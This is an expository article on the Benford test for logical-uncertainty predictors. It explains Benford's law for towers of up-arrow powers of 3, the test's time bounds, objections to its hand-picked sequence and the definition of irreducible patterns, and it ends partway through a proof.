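# The Benford test for predictors of hard-to-compute leading digits

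## Giving probabilities to digits that cannot yet be computed

The Benford test, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a minimum standard for computer programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It belongs to the study of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that the axioms of mathematics already settle but nobody has worked out. The test uses statements about the first digits of enormous whole numbers, such as "3↑³3 begins with a 1". The arrow stands for a kind of repeated power, and the resulting number is far too large to write down.

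The first digit of 3↑³3 is fixed, but Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, think it unlikely that anyone will ever know it. We can still give a probability that it is a 1. The number is a power of 3, and about 30% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, so 30% seems a better answer than 50%.

### Logical omniscience

People often assign probabilities to mathematical facts they have not computed. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives two examples. The first is the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed in the long run. The second is whether a large number N is prime. Before any trial divisions, the prime number theorem suggests a probability of about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in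 230 for a hundred-digit number.

Standard probability theory does not allow these guesses. It requires probabilities to be "coherent", which means that logically equivalent statements get the same probability and a trivial truth such as "A or not A" gets probability 1. Once a reasoner accepts the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1, even if nobody has proved it yet, and every refutable statement gets 0. This built-in assumption is called logical omniscience. Under it, the probability that 3↑³3 begins with a 1 is either 1 or 0, which is correct but does not help someone who cannot do the computation.

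Anyone who answers 30% therefore violates the probability axioms, as does any mathematician with a hunch about an open conjecture. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) remark in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* that such hunches mostly follow the axioms but cannot follow them entirely. Anyone developing a theory of logical uncertainty has to work out which axioms to keep.

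### Where 30 percent comes from

Any positive number x can be written as m times a power of ten, where m is at least 1 and less than 10. The first digit of x is the whole part of m. Since log10(x) is a whole number plus log10(m), its fractional part is log10(m), which alone determines the first digit. So x begins with a 1 exactly when m is less than 2, that is, when the fractional part of log10(x) is below log10(2) ≈ 0.30103.

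A problem from Underground Mathematics, a collection of school exercises, uses the method to find the first digit of 3^100. Since log10(3) ≈ 0.477121255, log10(3^100) is about 47.712. The fractional part, 0.712, lies between log10(5) ≈ 0.699 and log10(6) ≈ 0.778, so 3^100 begins with a 5.

If the fractional parts of many numbers' base-10 logarithms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 30.103% of them fall below log10(2), and those numbers begin with a 1. Numbers that begin with the digit d have fractional parts between log10(d) and log10(d+1), an interval of length log10(1+1/d), so 17.6% of the numbers begin with a 2, and the share falls with each digit to 4.6% for 9. This is Benford's law, named after the physicist Frank Benford, although according to Berger and Hill's *Benford's Law Strikes Back*, Simon Newcomb had found it in the 1880s.

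Powers of 3 spread evenly in this sense. Each multiplication by 3 adds log10(3), or 0.4771..., to the logarithm. Because log10(3) is irrational, the fractional parts never repeat, and in the long run they cover the interval evenly. Six of the first twenty powers, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with a 1.

However, the numbers in the test are a very sparse subset of the powers of 3, and a subset need not follow Benford's law. For example, the subset could contain only powers that begin with a 7. Fast growth does not guarantee that a sequence follows the law either. Berger and Hill describe a sequence in which each number is the square of the previous one, plus 1. If it starts at a carefully chosen value near 9.9496230, it grows extremely fast, but every number in it begins with a 9.

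The claim that the test's numbers follow Benford's law is an unproven conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues call it likely and add that it matters little, since any other Benford sequence that grows fast enough could replace this one. A related family of numbers, the towers n^(n^n), gives some numerical support. Of the thousand towers counted in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry *Initial digit of the decimal expansion of n^(n^n) or n^^3*, 302 begin with a 1, where Benford's law predicts 301.

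### Up-arrows

The arrow notation is due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Garrabrant and colleagues define the numbers they need by three rules:

- 3↑¹k = 3^k
- 3↑ⁿ1 = 3
- 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k−1))

One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑¹3 = 27. For two arrows the rules give 3↑²1 = 3, then 3↑²2 = 3↑¹3 = 27, then 3↑²3 = 3↑¹27 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. In general 3↑²k is a power tower of k threes, worked out from the top down.

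With three arrows, 3↑³2 is 3↑²3, which is again 7,625,597,484,987. The next value, 3↑³3, is 3↑²(7,625,597,484,987), a tower of that many threes. The sequence 3↑ⁿ3 adds one arrow at each step. Its first two members begin with 2 and 7, but the leading digit of the third cannot yet be computed.

### First digits and last digits

Building the tower one three at a time helps show how far out of reach its first digit is. *Number of digits in 3^^n* (Consigli, 2019) gives the digit counts for one to four threes. *Initial digit of the decimal expansion of the tetration 3^^n* (Ripà, 2026) gives the count for five threes and all the first digits.

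| Threes in the tower | Value | Number of digits | First digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7,625,597,484,987 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | about 1.258 × 10^3,638,334,640,024 | 3,638,334,640,025 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 to the power of the number above | about 6.002 × 10^3,638,334,640,023 | unknown |

The fourth row is the last one whose leading digit is easy to compute. The number is 3^7,625,597,484,987, so its base-10 logarithm is 7,625,597,484,987 × log10(3), which comes to 3,638,334,640,024.0997. The fractional part is 0.0997, and 10^0.0997 is 1.258, so the first digit is 1. This calculation doesn't require writing out the number's 3.6 trillion digits.

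But the multiplication needs a precise value of log10(3), because the exponent multiplies any error in it. The nine decimals that sufficed for 3^100 now put the logarithm off by more than 2,000, which makes the fractional part meaningless. Rounding to thirteen decimals gives a fractional part of 0.386 and a wrong first digit, 2, while rounding to fourteen gives 0.081 and the correct digit, 1. As a rule, the calculation needs log10(3) to about as many decimals as the exponent has digits, plus a few. OEIS's *Decimal expansion of 3^(3^(3^3)) = 3^^4* gives the first hundred digits, calculated in the same way with a hundred or so more decimals.

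For a tower of five threes, the exponent is the number in the fourth row, so the calculation needs log10(3) to about 3.64 trillion decimals. A computation nearly that long has been done for another constant. Numberworld (2025) hosts a report of the natural logarithm of 2 being computed to 3.1 trillion decimals on a single machine with 24 processor cores, and *1.5 trillion digits of log(2)* lists this as the largest computation of that constant so far. Googology Wiki's *Tetration* calls the five-storey tower a borderline case. Ripà describes its first digit as out of computational reach for now, but somebody may well find it.

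Computing the leading digit of a tower of six threes would require log₁₀ 3 to a number of decimal places that itself has 3.6 trillion digits. That is far more decimal places than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). The tower for 3↑³3 has about 7.6 trillion threes.

A better method for handling powers would not remove this obstacle, because the exponent in a tall tower is too long to write down. Computers can already find the top few digits of 2^N in time polynomial in the length of N, by a 2010 theorem of Hirvensalo, Karhumäki and Rabinovich reported in *More on Testing Dyson's Conjecture* (2014). The method appears to work for other bases too.

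The last digits of the same towers are easy to compute. The final digit of 3^E runs through the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1 as E grows, so it depends only on the remainder when E is divided by 4. In a tower of threes, E is an odd power of 3 and leaves remainder 3, so the tower ends in 7. The last two digits run through a cycle of length 20, and the same reasoning, which can be done by hand, shows that every tower of three or more threes, including 3↑³3, ends in 87.

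One has to reduce the exponent modulo the length of the cycle. Googology Wiki warns against a popular shortcut that keeps only the exponent's last digit. The shortcut replaces 2^16 with 2^6, which ends in 4, but 2^16 is 65,536, which ends in 6.

Last digits are easy to compute because we can replace a gigantic exponent with a small remainder. This doesn't work for first digits, since adding 1 to the exponent of a power of 3 moves the fractional part of its logarithm by 0.477, almost half the interval from 0 to 1. Googology Wiki explains the difficulty by writing log10(3) in base 3, which I find clearer than talk of precision.

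When log10(3) is written in base 3, multiplying it by 3^k moves the point k places to the right, so the first digit of 3^(3^k) depends on the base-3 digits of log10(3) after the k-th place. For 3↑³3, k is a tower of 7,625,597,484,985 threes. Finding its first digit is therefore much like Yuan's question about π, because both concern digits extremely far along the expansion of a familiar constant. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to such digits, and Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the first digit of 3↑³3 is "probably very difficult" to compute.

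### Sentences, proofs and time bounds

To state the problem exactly, Garrabrant and colleagues need a list of statements and a clock. The list, numbered φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, contains every sentence in the formal language of ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory with the axiom of choice. Mathematicians can build nearly all of ordinary mathematics on these axioms.

A proof in ZFC is a finite sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A machine can check such a sequence, so it can also search all possible sequences in order of length and eventually find any proof that exists. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. These sentences are called undecidable, and the best-known example is the continuum hypothesis.

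The statement "3↑³3 begins with a 1" can be proved or disproved by working out the number step by step. Vladimir_Nesov points out in *Knuth's Up-Arrow Notation* that a simple Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can do this. But the obvious proof or disproof is too long to fit in the universe.

A predictor is a program M that takes a number N and outputs a probability M(N) for the sentence φ_N. Garrabrant and colleagues measure a program's length in bits, the number of 0s and 1s needed to write it for one fixed universal machine. There are only finitely many programs of a given length, so a predictor can run through all the short ones and see what each does.

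The time bound T(N) is the maximum number of steps for which the predictor runs each program it simulates when judging φ_N. The predictor itself may take longer, up to a constant multiple of T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N) steps. T can be any increasing function that stays between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k.

The upper limit is extremely high by practical standards. But k stays fixed, while 3↑ⁿ3 gains an arrow each time n increases by 1, and the sentences about these numbers are short enough that the number N assigned to each sentence grows slowly by comparison. From some n onwards, 3↑ⁿ3 has more digits than the predictor has steps.

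### Judging a predictor along a sequence

Suppose that 3↑³3 begins with a 1. Then 50% was closer to the truth than 30%, and 99% was closer still, so a single sentence is not enough to show that 30% was the better answer.

A long run of similar sentences can show which probabilities are better. Suppose we score each prediction by the squared difference between its probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower scores are better. If 30.103% of the sentences are true, a predictor that always answers 0.5 averages 0.25 per sentence, while one that always answers 0.30103 averages about 0.21, the lowest score any constant answer can get. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a class of questions that have come out true 25% of the time. A quick answer to a new question from that class should be close to 0.25.

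The other reason for using a sequence is time. Earlier proposals let a program revise its probabilities forever and judged it by the values it approached. Garrabrant explains the problem with this in an account published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work. A machine that searches through all proofs will eventually assign the correct value, 1 or 0, to any sentence that has a proof or a disproof. Until then it can assign any probability, such as 50% or 99%, without affecting the final value. For a sentence such as the one about 3↑³3, the final value therefore doesn't show how good the guess was.

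Garrabrant's remedy is to make the questions harder as the machine gets more time. In his example, the machine gives the probability that a digit of π is a 5, for digits at positions that grow much faster than the time allowed. A good predictor's probabilities should approach 1/10 along this sequence, even though with unlimited time it could compute each digit and answer 0 or 1. The Benford test applies the same idea to the probability that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1, which should approach log10(2).

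A drawback of judging by a limit is that it ignores any finite number of answers. A predictor could assign probability 0.99 to each of the first billion sentences of the sequence, including the one about 3↑³3, and still converge to 0.30103.

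## The test: does 3↑ⁿ3 begin with a 1?

The sentence "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" has a position in the list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Call this position s_n. In the October 2015 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues define the Benford test as follows:

- T is an increasing function, and N ≤ T(N) ≤ 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k.
- R(N) = T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N).
- The predictor M must give its answer for φ_N within O(R(N)) steps, that is, within some constant multiple of R(N).
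- M passes if M(s_n) converges to log10(2) ≈ 0.30103 as n grows.

Convergence means that for any margin, however narrow, all the answers from some n onwards are within that margin of log10(2), which is about 0.301. With a margin of 0.01, they must eventually stay between about 0.291 and 0.311. A predictor that alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 fails, although its average is about right. So does a predictor that answers 0.301 except at every thousandth sentence, where it answers 0.99. But a programmer can satisfy the definition by writing log10(2) into the program.

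### What the time bounds are for

The lower limit on T gives programs enough time to read the question. Suppose the list puts shorter sentences before longer ones. A sentence of twenty symbols from a ten-symbol alphabet then has a position N of around 10^20, and 10^20 steps are plenty to read the symbols and recognise what kind of sentence they form. Even with T(N) = N, the smallest choice, R(N) for this sentence is more than 10^101 steps. No physical computer could run for that long, so "quickly" is used very loosely here.

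The upper limit on time prevents the predictor from computing the digits. A predictor with enough time to compute them would always answer correctly but still fail the test, because its answers would all be 0 or 1 and so could not converge to 0.301.

The definition allows T(N) = 3↑²N, a power tower of N threes. If the sentence about 3↑³3 has position 10^20, the predictor may run for longer than a tower of 10^20 threes. The number 3↑³3 is a tower of only 7.6 trillion threes, so the predictor can compute its first digit. It can't do this for n = 4, because the number of threes in the tower for 3↑⁴3 is far larger than 3↑³3, while the sentence is no longer than before and its position is still around 10^20. A larger k only raises the n at which the predictor fails.

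The formula for R matches the running time of the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues proved passes the Benford test. The algorithm runs at most about N⁴ simulations of other programs, each for up to T(N) steps. Simulating T steps takes about T · log T steps.

This gives the predictor more time than the programs it simulates. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no program running for T(N) steps can find a useful pattern in the first digits. But if there were a pattern that took more than T(N) steps to find but fewer than R(N), a predictor could use it to give better answers than 0.301, and it would fail the test for doing so.

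### The other eight digits

Garrabrant and colleagues score only the digit 1, but the same requirement makes sense for any first digit d. The same reasoning gives a target of log10(1+1/d), the Benford frequency of d.

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.301 | 0.176 | 0.125 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.046 |

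However, a predictor can pass the test in this form and still assign the wrong probabilities to other digits. For example, it could converge to 0.301 for the digit 1 and to 0.9 for the digit 2.

The rule also applies to longer strings of leading digits. Berger and Hill give the general formula. Under it, a number begins with the digits 314 with probability log10(1+1/314), or about 0.0014.

The choice of base ten matters because in base 3, every power of 3 is written as a 1 followed by zeros. The corresponding sentence is then true for every n, and a good predictor should assign it a probability close to 1.

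### How the test changed during 2015

Garrabrant first presented the test in a series of online posts, using the Ackermann numbers A(n) = n↑ⁿn. The first three are 1, 4 and 3↑³3. Because the base changes with n, there are exceptions. When n is a power of 10, A(n) is also a power of 10 and begins with a 1. The target was therefore 1 for those values of n and log10(2) for all others.

The first version also used a different kind of predictor, a program that could flip random coins and that output a bit for each sentence, 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". To pass, a program had to output 1 with a probability that approached the target. If it ran out of time, a fair coin flip decided its answer.

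A later post in the series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Irreducible Patterns*, replaced A(n) with 3↑ⁿ3, so that every sentence has the same reasonable answer and the definitions have fewer messy cases. The post also replaced the random programs with deterministic ones that output a probability, and remarked that this makes the task no easier. A program that can output the probability 0.301 can also use coin flips to output a 1 with that probability, whereas a program that outputs random bits needs extra work to compute how often it would output a 1.

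The series was using the new form by 6 July 2015, the date of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, which proves that an algorithm called BenfordLearner passes the test. The October paper uses the same form.

The posts give the target as 1/log(10). If the logarithm has base 2, this is 1/log2(10) = log10(2) ≈ 0.301. With natural logarithms, it would be about 0.434.

### Two assumptions behind the target

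Garrabrant and colleagues state two assumptions that must both hold for log10(2) to be the right answer. The frequency assumption is that, in the long run, a fraction log10(2) of the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 begin with a 1, as Benford's law predicts. The no-shortcut assumption is that no quick program can find a better probability than log10(2) on any part of the sequence.

In the first version of the test, Garrabrant stated the no-shortcut assumption in terms of guessing whether each sentence is true by flipping a weighted coin. The coin came up "true" 30.1% of the time, except for powers of 10, when it always did. The assumption was that no program within the time limit has a better chance of getting the first n sentences all right, except by a constant factor. If 30.1% of the sentences are true, the probability of guessing n of them correctly is about 0.542ⁿ with the weighted coin, compared with 0.5ⁿ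 with a fair coin.

### Powers of 3

The ordinary powers of 3 (3, 9, 27, 81 and so on) show why the frequency assumption is not enough. They provably obey Benford's law. *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics* (Cai, Faust and colleagues, 2019) reports that 301,029,995 of the first billion powers begin with a 1, compared with the 301,029,995.66 that Benford's law predicts.

This agreement is much closer than chance would give, which suggests that the digits are not behaving randomly. If someone picked a billion first digits by rolling a suitably weighted die, the count would typically miss the prediction by about 10,000.

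The pattern is visible in the digits themselves. He, Hildebrand and colleagues (2018), in *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences*, list the first digits of the first fifty powers of 3. The first thirty are:

3928272615 1514141313 1392827262

If a power of 3 begins with a 1, the next power of 3 never does. The first is a power of ten times some m between 1 and 2, so the next is the same power of ten times 3m, which lies between 3 and 6 and therefore begins with a 3, 4 or 5. The power after that begins with a 1 about 85% of the time, because 9m lies between 10 and 18 unless m is below 1.111.

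A predictor that uses only whether the previous power began with a 1 can do better than one that always answers 0.301. After a 1 it should answer 0. Otherwise it should answer 0.301/0.699, or about 0.43, because all the 1s fall in the remaining 69.9% of cases. Its average squared error is about 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the constant answer.

He and colleagues measure how restricted the sequence is by counting the different blocks of consecutive first digits that occur in it. For powers of 3, there are exactly 6n+3 blocks of length n. Independent random digits would eventually produce all 81 possible pairs and nearly 3.5 billion blocks of length ten, but the powers of 3 produce only 15 pairs and 63 blocks of length ten.

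A good predictor can calculate each leading digit directly from n · log10(3), as in the example of 3^100, so it doesn't need these patterns. Even the smallest time bound, T(N) = N, leaves ample time for this once n is large. The right probabilities for powers of 3 are therefore 0 and 1, even though the share of true sentences equals the probability that the Benford test rewards.

### Independence is not enough either

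A sequence might avoid the problem if its neighbouring first digits were independent of one another. Cai, Hildebrand and Li (2018) studied when this happens in *A Local Benford Law for a Class of Arithmetic Sequences*. They call a sequence "locally Benford distributed of order k" if, roughly, k consecutive first digits behave like k independent draws from the Benford frequencies, so order 1 is Benford's law.

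The sequences 2ⁿ and 3ⁿ reach only order 1. The sequence 2^(n²), which begins 2, 16, 512, 65,536, reaches order 2, so the leading digits of consecutive terms are independent. Among its first billion terms, two consecutive terms both begin with a 1 in 9.06257% of cases, compared with the 9.06191% expected if the digits are independent.

Three consecutive terms of 2^(n²) are not independent, because any two of them determine the third. If the terms are a, b and c, then a · c = 4b². For example, 2 × 512 = 4 × 16². So when a and b both begin with a 1, c also begins with a 1 only about 11% of the time, instead of 30%.

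A higher power in the exponent moves the dependence further out, and in general the sequence 2^(n^d) has order d. But the first digits remain easy to compute by multiplying log10(2) by n^d with enough decimals. So the no-shortcut assumption is much stronger than statistical independence, because it has to exclude every quick calculation, including those that don't use the neighbouring digits.

### Faster growth and open problems

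The Benford test uses fast-growing numbers to make such calculations impossible, but faster growth also makes Benford's law harder to prove. According to Cai, Hildebrand and Li, it is an open problem whether the law holds even for 2^(2ⁿ). This is the sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, in which each number is the square of the one before.

The difficulty lies in the binary digits of log10(2), which begin 0.010011010001. The base-10 logarithm of 2^(2ⁿ) is 2ⁿ · log10(2), so its fractional part consists of the digits after the n-th place, as with log10(3) in base 3. Benford's law requires these fractional parts to spread evenly as n grows.

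This happens exactly when log10(2) is "normal" in base 2, meaning that every block of k binary digits appears in its expansion with frequency 1/2^k. (Benford's law here covers the frequencies of longer openings such as 314 as well as single digits.) The first k binary digits of a fractional part locate it within an interval of length 1/2^k, so blocks of each length are equally frequent exactly when the fractional parts are evenly spread.

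Nobody has proved that log10(2) is normal. According to *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two* (2025), mathematicians widely expect most familiar constants to be normal in every base, but have not proved it for any of them in even one base. The paper also reports that in the first million base-3 digits of a related constant, log₃(2), blocks of three digits appeared with frequencies close to the expected 1/27. Such counts are encouraging, but they cannot rule out different frequencies in later digits.

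Even if 2^(2ⁿ) obeys Benford's law, the first digits of neighbouring terms are not independent, as Cai and colleagues prove in their work on local distribution. Each term is the square of the one before, so a term that begins with a 1 is followed by one that begins with a 1, 2 or 3. If Benford's law holds, that next term begins with a 1 half the time.

The same paper contains a more hopeful result about sequences of the form a^(θⁿ), where a is a fixed number above 1. For almost all θ above 1, the first digits of any number of consecutive terms behave independently. "Almost all" means that a randomly chosen θ has this property with probability 1. The result does not establish the property for any particular θ, and θ = 2 is an exception.

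Berger and Hill describe a similar gap for sequences in which each number is the square of the previous one, plus 1. A randomly chosen starting value gives a Benford sequence with probability 1. But it is an open question whether the sequence starting at 0 (0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, ...) obeys the law. According to *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, mathematicians had no theory for deciding this as of 2019.

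The test's sequence is also a particular sequence, but harder to analyse than these. The number after 3↑ⁿ3 is 3↑ⁿ(3↑ⁿ3), so it depends on the exact value of 3↑ⁿ3 and not just on its leading digits. There is no evident counterpart to the simple rule that connects a number with its square.

A proof that log10(3) is normal in base 3 would not settle the matter either. The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 depends on the base-3 digits of log10(3) after a place that depends on n, and these places are extremely far apart. Normality is a property of the whole expansion, so the digits around such rare places could follow any pattern without affecting it.

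| Sequence | Benford's law | Neighbouring first digits | Finding the first digit of the n-th term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3ⁿ | proved | pairs are dependent | quick |
| 2^(n²) | proved | pairs are independent, triples are not | quick |
| 2^(2ⁿ) | open | pairs are dependent | quick, using roughly the first n binary digits of log10(2) |
| 3↑ⁿ3 | open, but likely | open | no feasible method from n = 3 onwards |

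### Would another sequence do?

If the leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3 turn out not to follow Benford's law, another fast-growing sequence that does follow it could replace 3↑ⁿ3, as Garrabrant and colleagues remark in a footnote to the 2016 version of the paper.

Taken literally, though, the footnote allows sequences that have a shortcut. One example is 3ⁿ × 10^(3↑ⁿ3), which grows even faster than 3↑ⁿ3. Multiplying 3ⁿ by a power of ten only adds zeros at the end, so this sequence has the same first digits as 3ⁿ, which provably obey Benford's law and are quick to compute. A replacement must also satisfy the no-shortcut assumption, which fast growth does not guarantee. Garrabrant's advice to doubtful readers of the first version was more exact. They could substitute any sequence they believed to be pseudorandom, meaning that its truth values look random to every quick program.

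No one has proved the no-shortcut assumption for 3↑ⁿ3. A proof would have to cover every program that runs within the time bound, including programs that nobody has thought of. The only support for the assumption is that no one has found a way to compute the first digit without using so many decimals of log10(3). A fast algorithm for the first digits of tall power towers could refute it.

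## The hand-picked sequence objection and the generalized test

A program that ignores its input and always outputs 0.30103 passes the Benford test, apart from a rounding error. The value of log10(2) to ten decimals is 0.3010299957, so a strict pass requires the program to output more decimals as N grows, which takes a few more lines of code. The constant program assigns a probability of about 30% to both "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 = 3".

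Garrabrant and colleagues concede, right after defining the test, that it is easy to pass by hard-coding the probability and more difficult to pass "in a natural way". They never define "natural". MIRI's announcement of the paper uses "in a nontrivial way" instead and doesn't define that either.

Hard-coding would be difficult to define. Banning log10(2) from the program's text would not work, because a program can compute it as 1 − log10(5) or estimate it by counting how many powers of 3 begin with a 1. It isn't clear that the counting program cheats, because Garrabrant and colleagues use similar reasoning in the 2016 version of the paper. They say the reasonable approach to 3↑³3 is to treat it as a power of 3 and answer log10(2). A programmer who writes this advice into a program has hard-coded the result, but a program that arrives at it unaided is doing what the test is supposed to detect.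 The test depends only on outputs, so it cannot distinguish these two programs, which give identical answers.

### The objection at full strength

The constant predictor is the extreme case of a wider problem, which is that Garrabrant chose the sequence by hand. A predictor can be right about 3↑ⁿ3 and wrong about everything else in mathematics. (The forum series also had a "weak" version of the test, in which the program may even know that no other sentences count.)

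The test's target also depends on two unproved assumptions, that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 follow Benford's law and that no quick program can predict them. If either is false, predictors that give a wrong answer pass and better ones fail. Because the test concerns only the limit, a predictor that passes may still be wrong on every sentence anyone will ever ask about.

Reviewers made this last complaint about two companion papers by Garrabrant and other colleagues, though not about the Benford test itself. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), collected by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, one reviewer calls a guarantee about the limit very weak, since "asymptotics is 'easy'", and finds it close to self-defeating to assume unbounded computing power in a theory about the shortage of computing power. Another points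 out that a program with such a guarantee may assign probability 1 to a statement it has not proved, as long as it would correct that probability with more time.

These complaints also apply to the Benford test. However, a third reviewer wanted to see "concrete natural examples" in which a new method assigns sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. The sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 are such an example, which is the best reason for using a hand-picked sequence.

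### Steiner's doubts

In the comments on the original forum post, Charlie Steiner doubted that the test was a reasonable demand "at all levels of computational resources". The post still used the Ackermann numbers n↑ⁿn, which Steiner observed are even whenever n is even. A predictor with a little computing time could use facts like this one.

Garrabrant replied in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that the test is about the first digit, which has little to do with parity. Steiner agreed that he had confused himself. He was still not totally sure about Benford's law but was happy to assume it for the sake of argument.

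Garrabrant advises doubters to substitute any sequence they believe is pseudorandom. They would still rely on an equally unproved assumption, but about a sequence they chose. The substitution also does not prevent hard-coding, because somebody can write the new sequence's probability into a program, or the probabilities for a list of a thousand sequences. To rule this out, the test has to cover every suitable sequence at once, including those the programmer has never thought of, and that requires an exact definition of "suitable".

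### Irreducible patterns

Garrabrant and colleagues call the suitable sets of sentences irreducible patterns. Let S be an infinite set of positions in the list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, such as the positions of the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets these conditions:

- ZFC proves or disproves φ_N for every N in S.
- Some program Z recognises S quickly, which means that it accepts N within T(N) steps if N is in S, and does not accept any other number.
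- There is a constant c such that every selection rule W and every whole number m ≥ 3 satisfy

|r(m,W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

whenever W selects at least m members of S.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| W | a selection rule, that is, any program; it selects N if it accepts N within T(N) steps |
| k(W) | the length of W in bits |
| m | how many of the selected sentences we look at, starting from the first |
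| r(m,W) | the share of provable sentences among those m |
| p | the probability that belongs to the whole pattern |
| c | a constant that may be large, but has to serve for all W and all m |

For example, W might select the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 in which n is odd. If 3 of the first 10 selected sentences are provable, then r(10,W) is 0.3. The right-hand side of the inequality limits how far this share may be from p.

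With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the allowance for rules of 20 and 100 bits is as follows.

| Sentences selected (m) | Allowance, 20-bit rule | Allowance, 100-bit rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.47 | 12.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.298 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.162 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0034 | 0.017 |

Two shares cannot differ by more than 1, so allowances above 1 have no effect. If p is 0.301, the share of true sentences can be anywhere from 0.3% to 59.9% among a 20-bit rule's first 10,000 sentences, but must be between 26.9% and 33.3% among its first million.

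The allowance grows with the length of the rule because a long program can store answers. For example, a rule could use a 1,000-bit list recording which of the first 1,000 sentences are true, and select only those. If 301 are true, then 100% of the selected sentences are true instead of 30%, a gap of 0.7. But at k(W) = 1,000 and m = 301 the allowance is about 76, so this rule does not disqualify the pattern. Because any stored list is finite, a rule can beat p indefinitely only by computing answers that it has not stored.

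The inequality combines the frequency assumption and the no-shortcut assumption. When W selects every sentence in S, the inequality requires the share of true sentences in S to approach p. Applied to all the other selection rules, it gives the no-shortcut condition, because a quick program that could identify where true sentences are more common would be a selection rule that violates the inequality.

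For example, a quick program can select only the true sentences of the form "3ⁿ begins with a 1". The share of true sentences in its selection is then always 1, which is 0.699 above 0.301. If the program is 1,000 bits long and c = 1, it violates the inequality after selecting about 5.6 million sentences. A larger c only delays this. The sentences form two patterns, one with p = 1 that contains all the true sentences and one with p = 0 that contains all the false ones, rather than a single pattern with probability 0.301.

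Whether a set is irreducible also depends on the time bound T, so the definition partly answers Steiner's doubt about computational resources. For example, if T(N) = N, no known program can compute the first digit of a tower of n threes in time once n is large, so the sentences "a tower of n threes begins with a 1" may well form an irreducible pattern with probability 0.301. If T(N) = 3↑³N, there is time to compute all the first digits, and the set splits in two as the powers of 3 do.

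### Why the iterated logarithm

The formula √(log log m)/√m comes from a theorem about coin flips. If a coin lands "true" with probability p, the share of "true" in m flips typically differs from p by about √(p(1−p)/m). For p = 0.301 and a million flips, this difference is about 0.00046.

An allowance of, say, ten times this size would be ample for any one value of m. But the inequality has to hold for every m, and an infinite series of flips gives a rare deviation infinitely many chances to occur. With probability 1, the share's deviation will exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√m, however large, infinitely often.

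The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact boundary, √(2p(1−p) log log m)/√m. With probability 1, the share's distance from p exceeds 1.01 times this boundary only finitely often, but exceeds 0.99 times it infinitely often. So an allowance that shrank faster than √(log log m)/√m would disqualify real coins, and one that shrank more slowly would admit sequences that stray further from p than coins do.

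The √(log log m) correction is small in practice, only about 2.3 even at m = 10^80. The factors c and k(W) matter far more. At a million flips, the boundary for p = 0.301 is 0.00105, while a 20-bit rule with c = 1 has an allowance of 0.032.

### Coin flips qualify

Garrabrant and colleagues use a random model to show that the definition can be satisfied, even though it quantifies over all programs. In place of actual provability, they flip an independent coin for each N in S and label φ_N "provable" with probability p. They prove that S is then almost surely (with probability 1) an irreducible pattern with probability p.

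For a given rule W, let Φ(W) be the largest value of |r(m,W) − p| · √m/√(log log m) over all m ≥ 3. The inequality then amounts to Φ(W) < c · k(W), and the proof requires one c that works for every program.

The argument starts with a single program W, for which Φ(W) is finite with probability 1 by the law of the iterated logarithm. So for any small probability ε, there is a number c₂ that Φ(W) exceeds with probability at most ε. The same c₂ works for every W, because a rule selects sentences without access to the flips, so the flips for the selected sentences are always a fresh series.

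Very large values of Φ(W) are extremely unlikely. To get above 2c₂ + 1, the deviation must first pass c₂, which has probability at most ε. Later flips must then push it up by another c₂. Those flips are independent of the earlier ones, so this also has probability at most ε, and both happen with probability at most ε². The extra 1 is needed because the flip that crosses c₂ can carry the deviation slightly past it. Repeating the argument j times shows that Φ(W) reaches j · (c₂ + 1) with probability at most ε^j.

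The proof then adds up the failures of all programs. There are infinitely many programs, so the sum could be infinite. Garrabrant and colleagues sort the programs by length into groups, where group ℓ holds the programs with at least 2^ℓ but fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) bits (1 bit, 2 to 3 bits, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, and so on). They set c = c₂ + 1.

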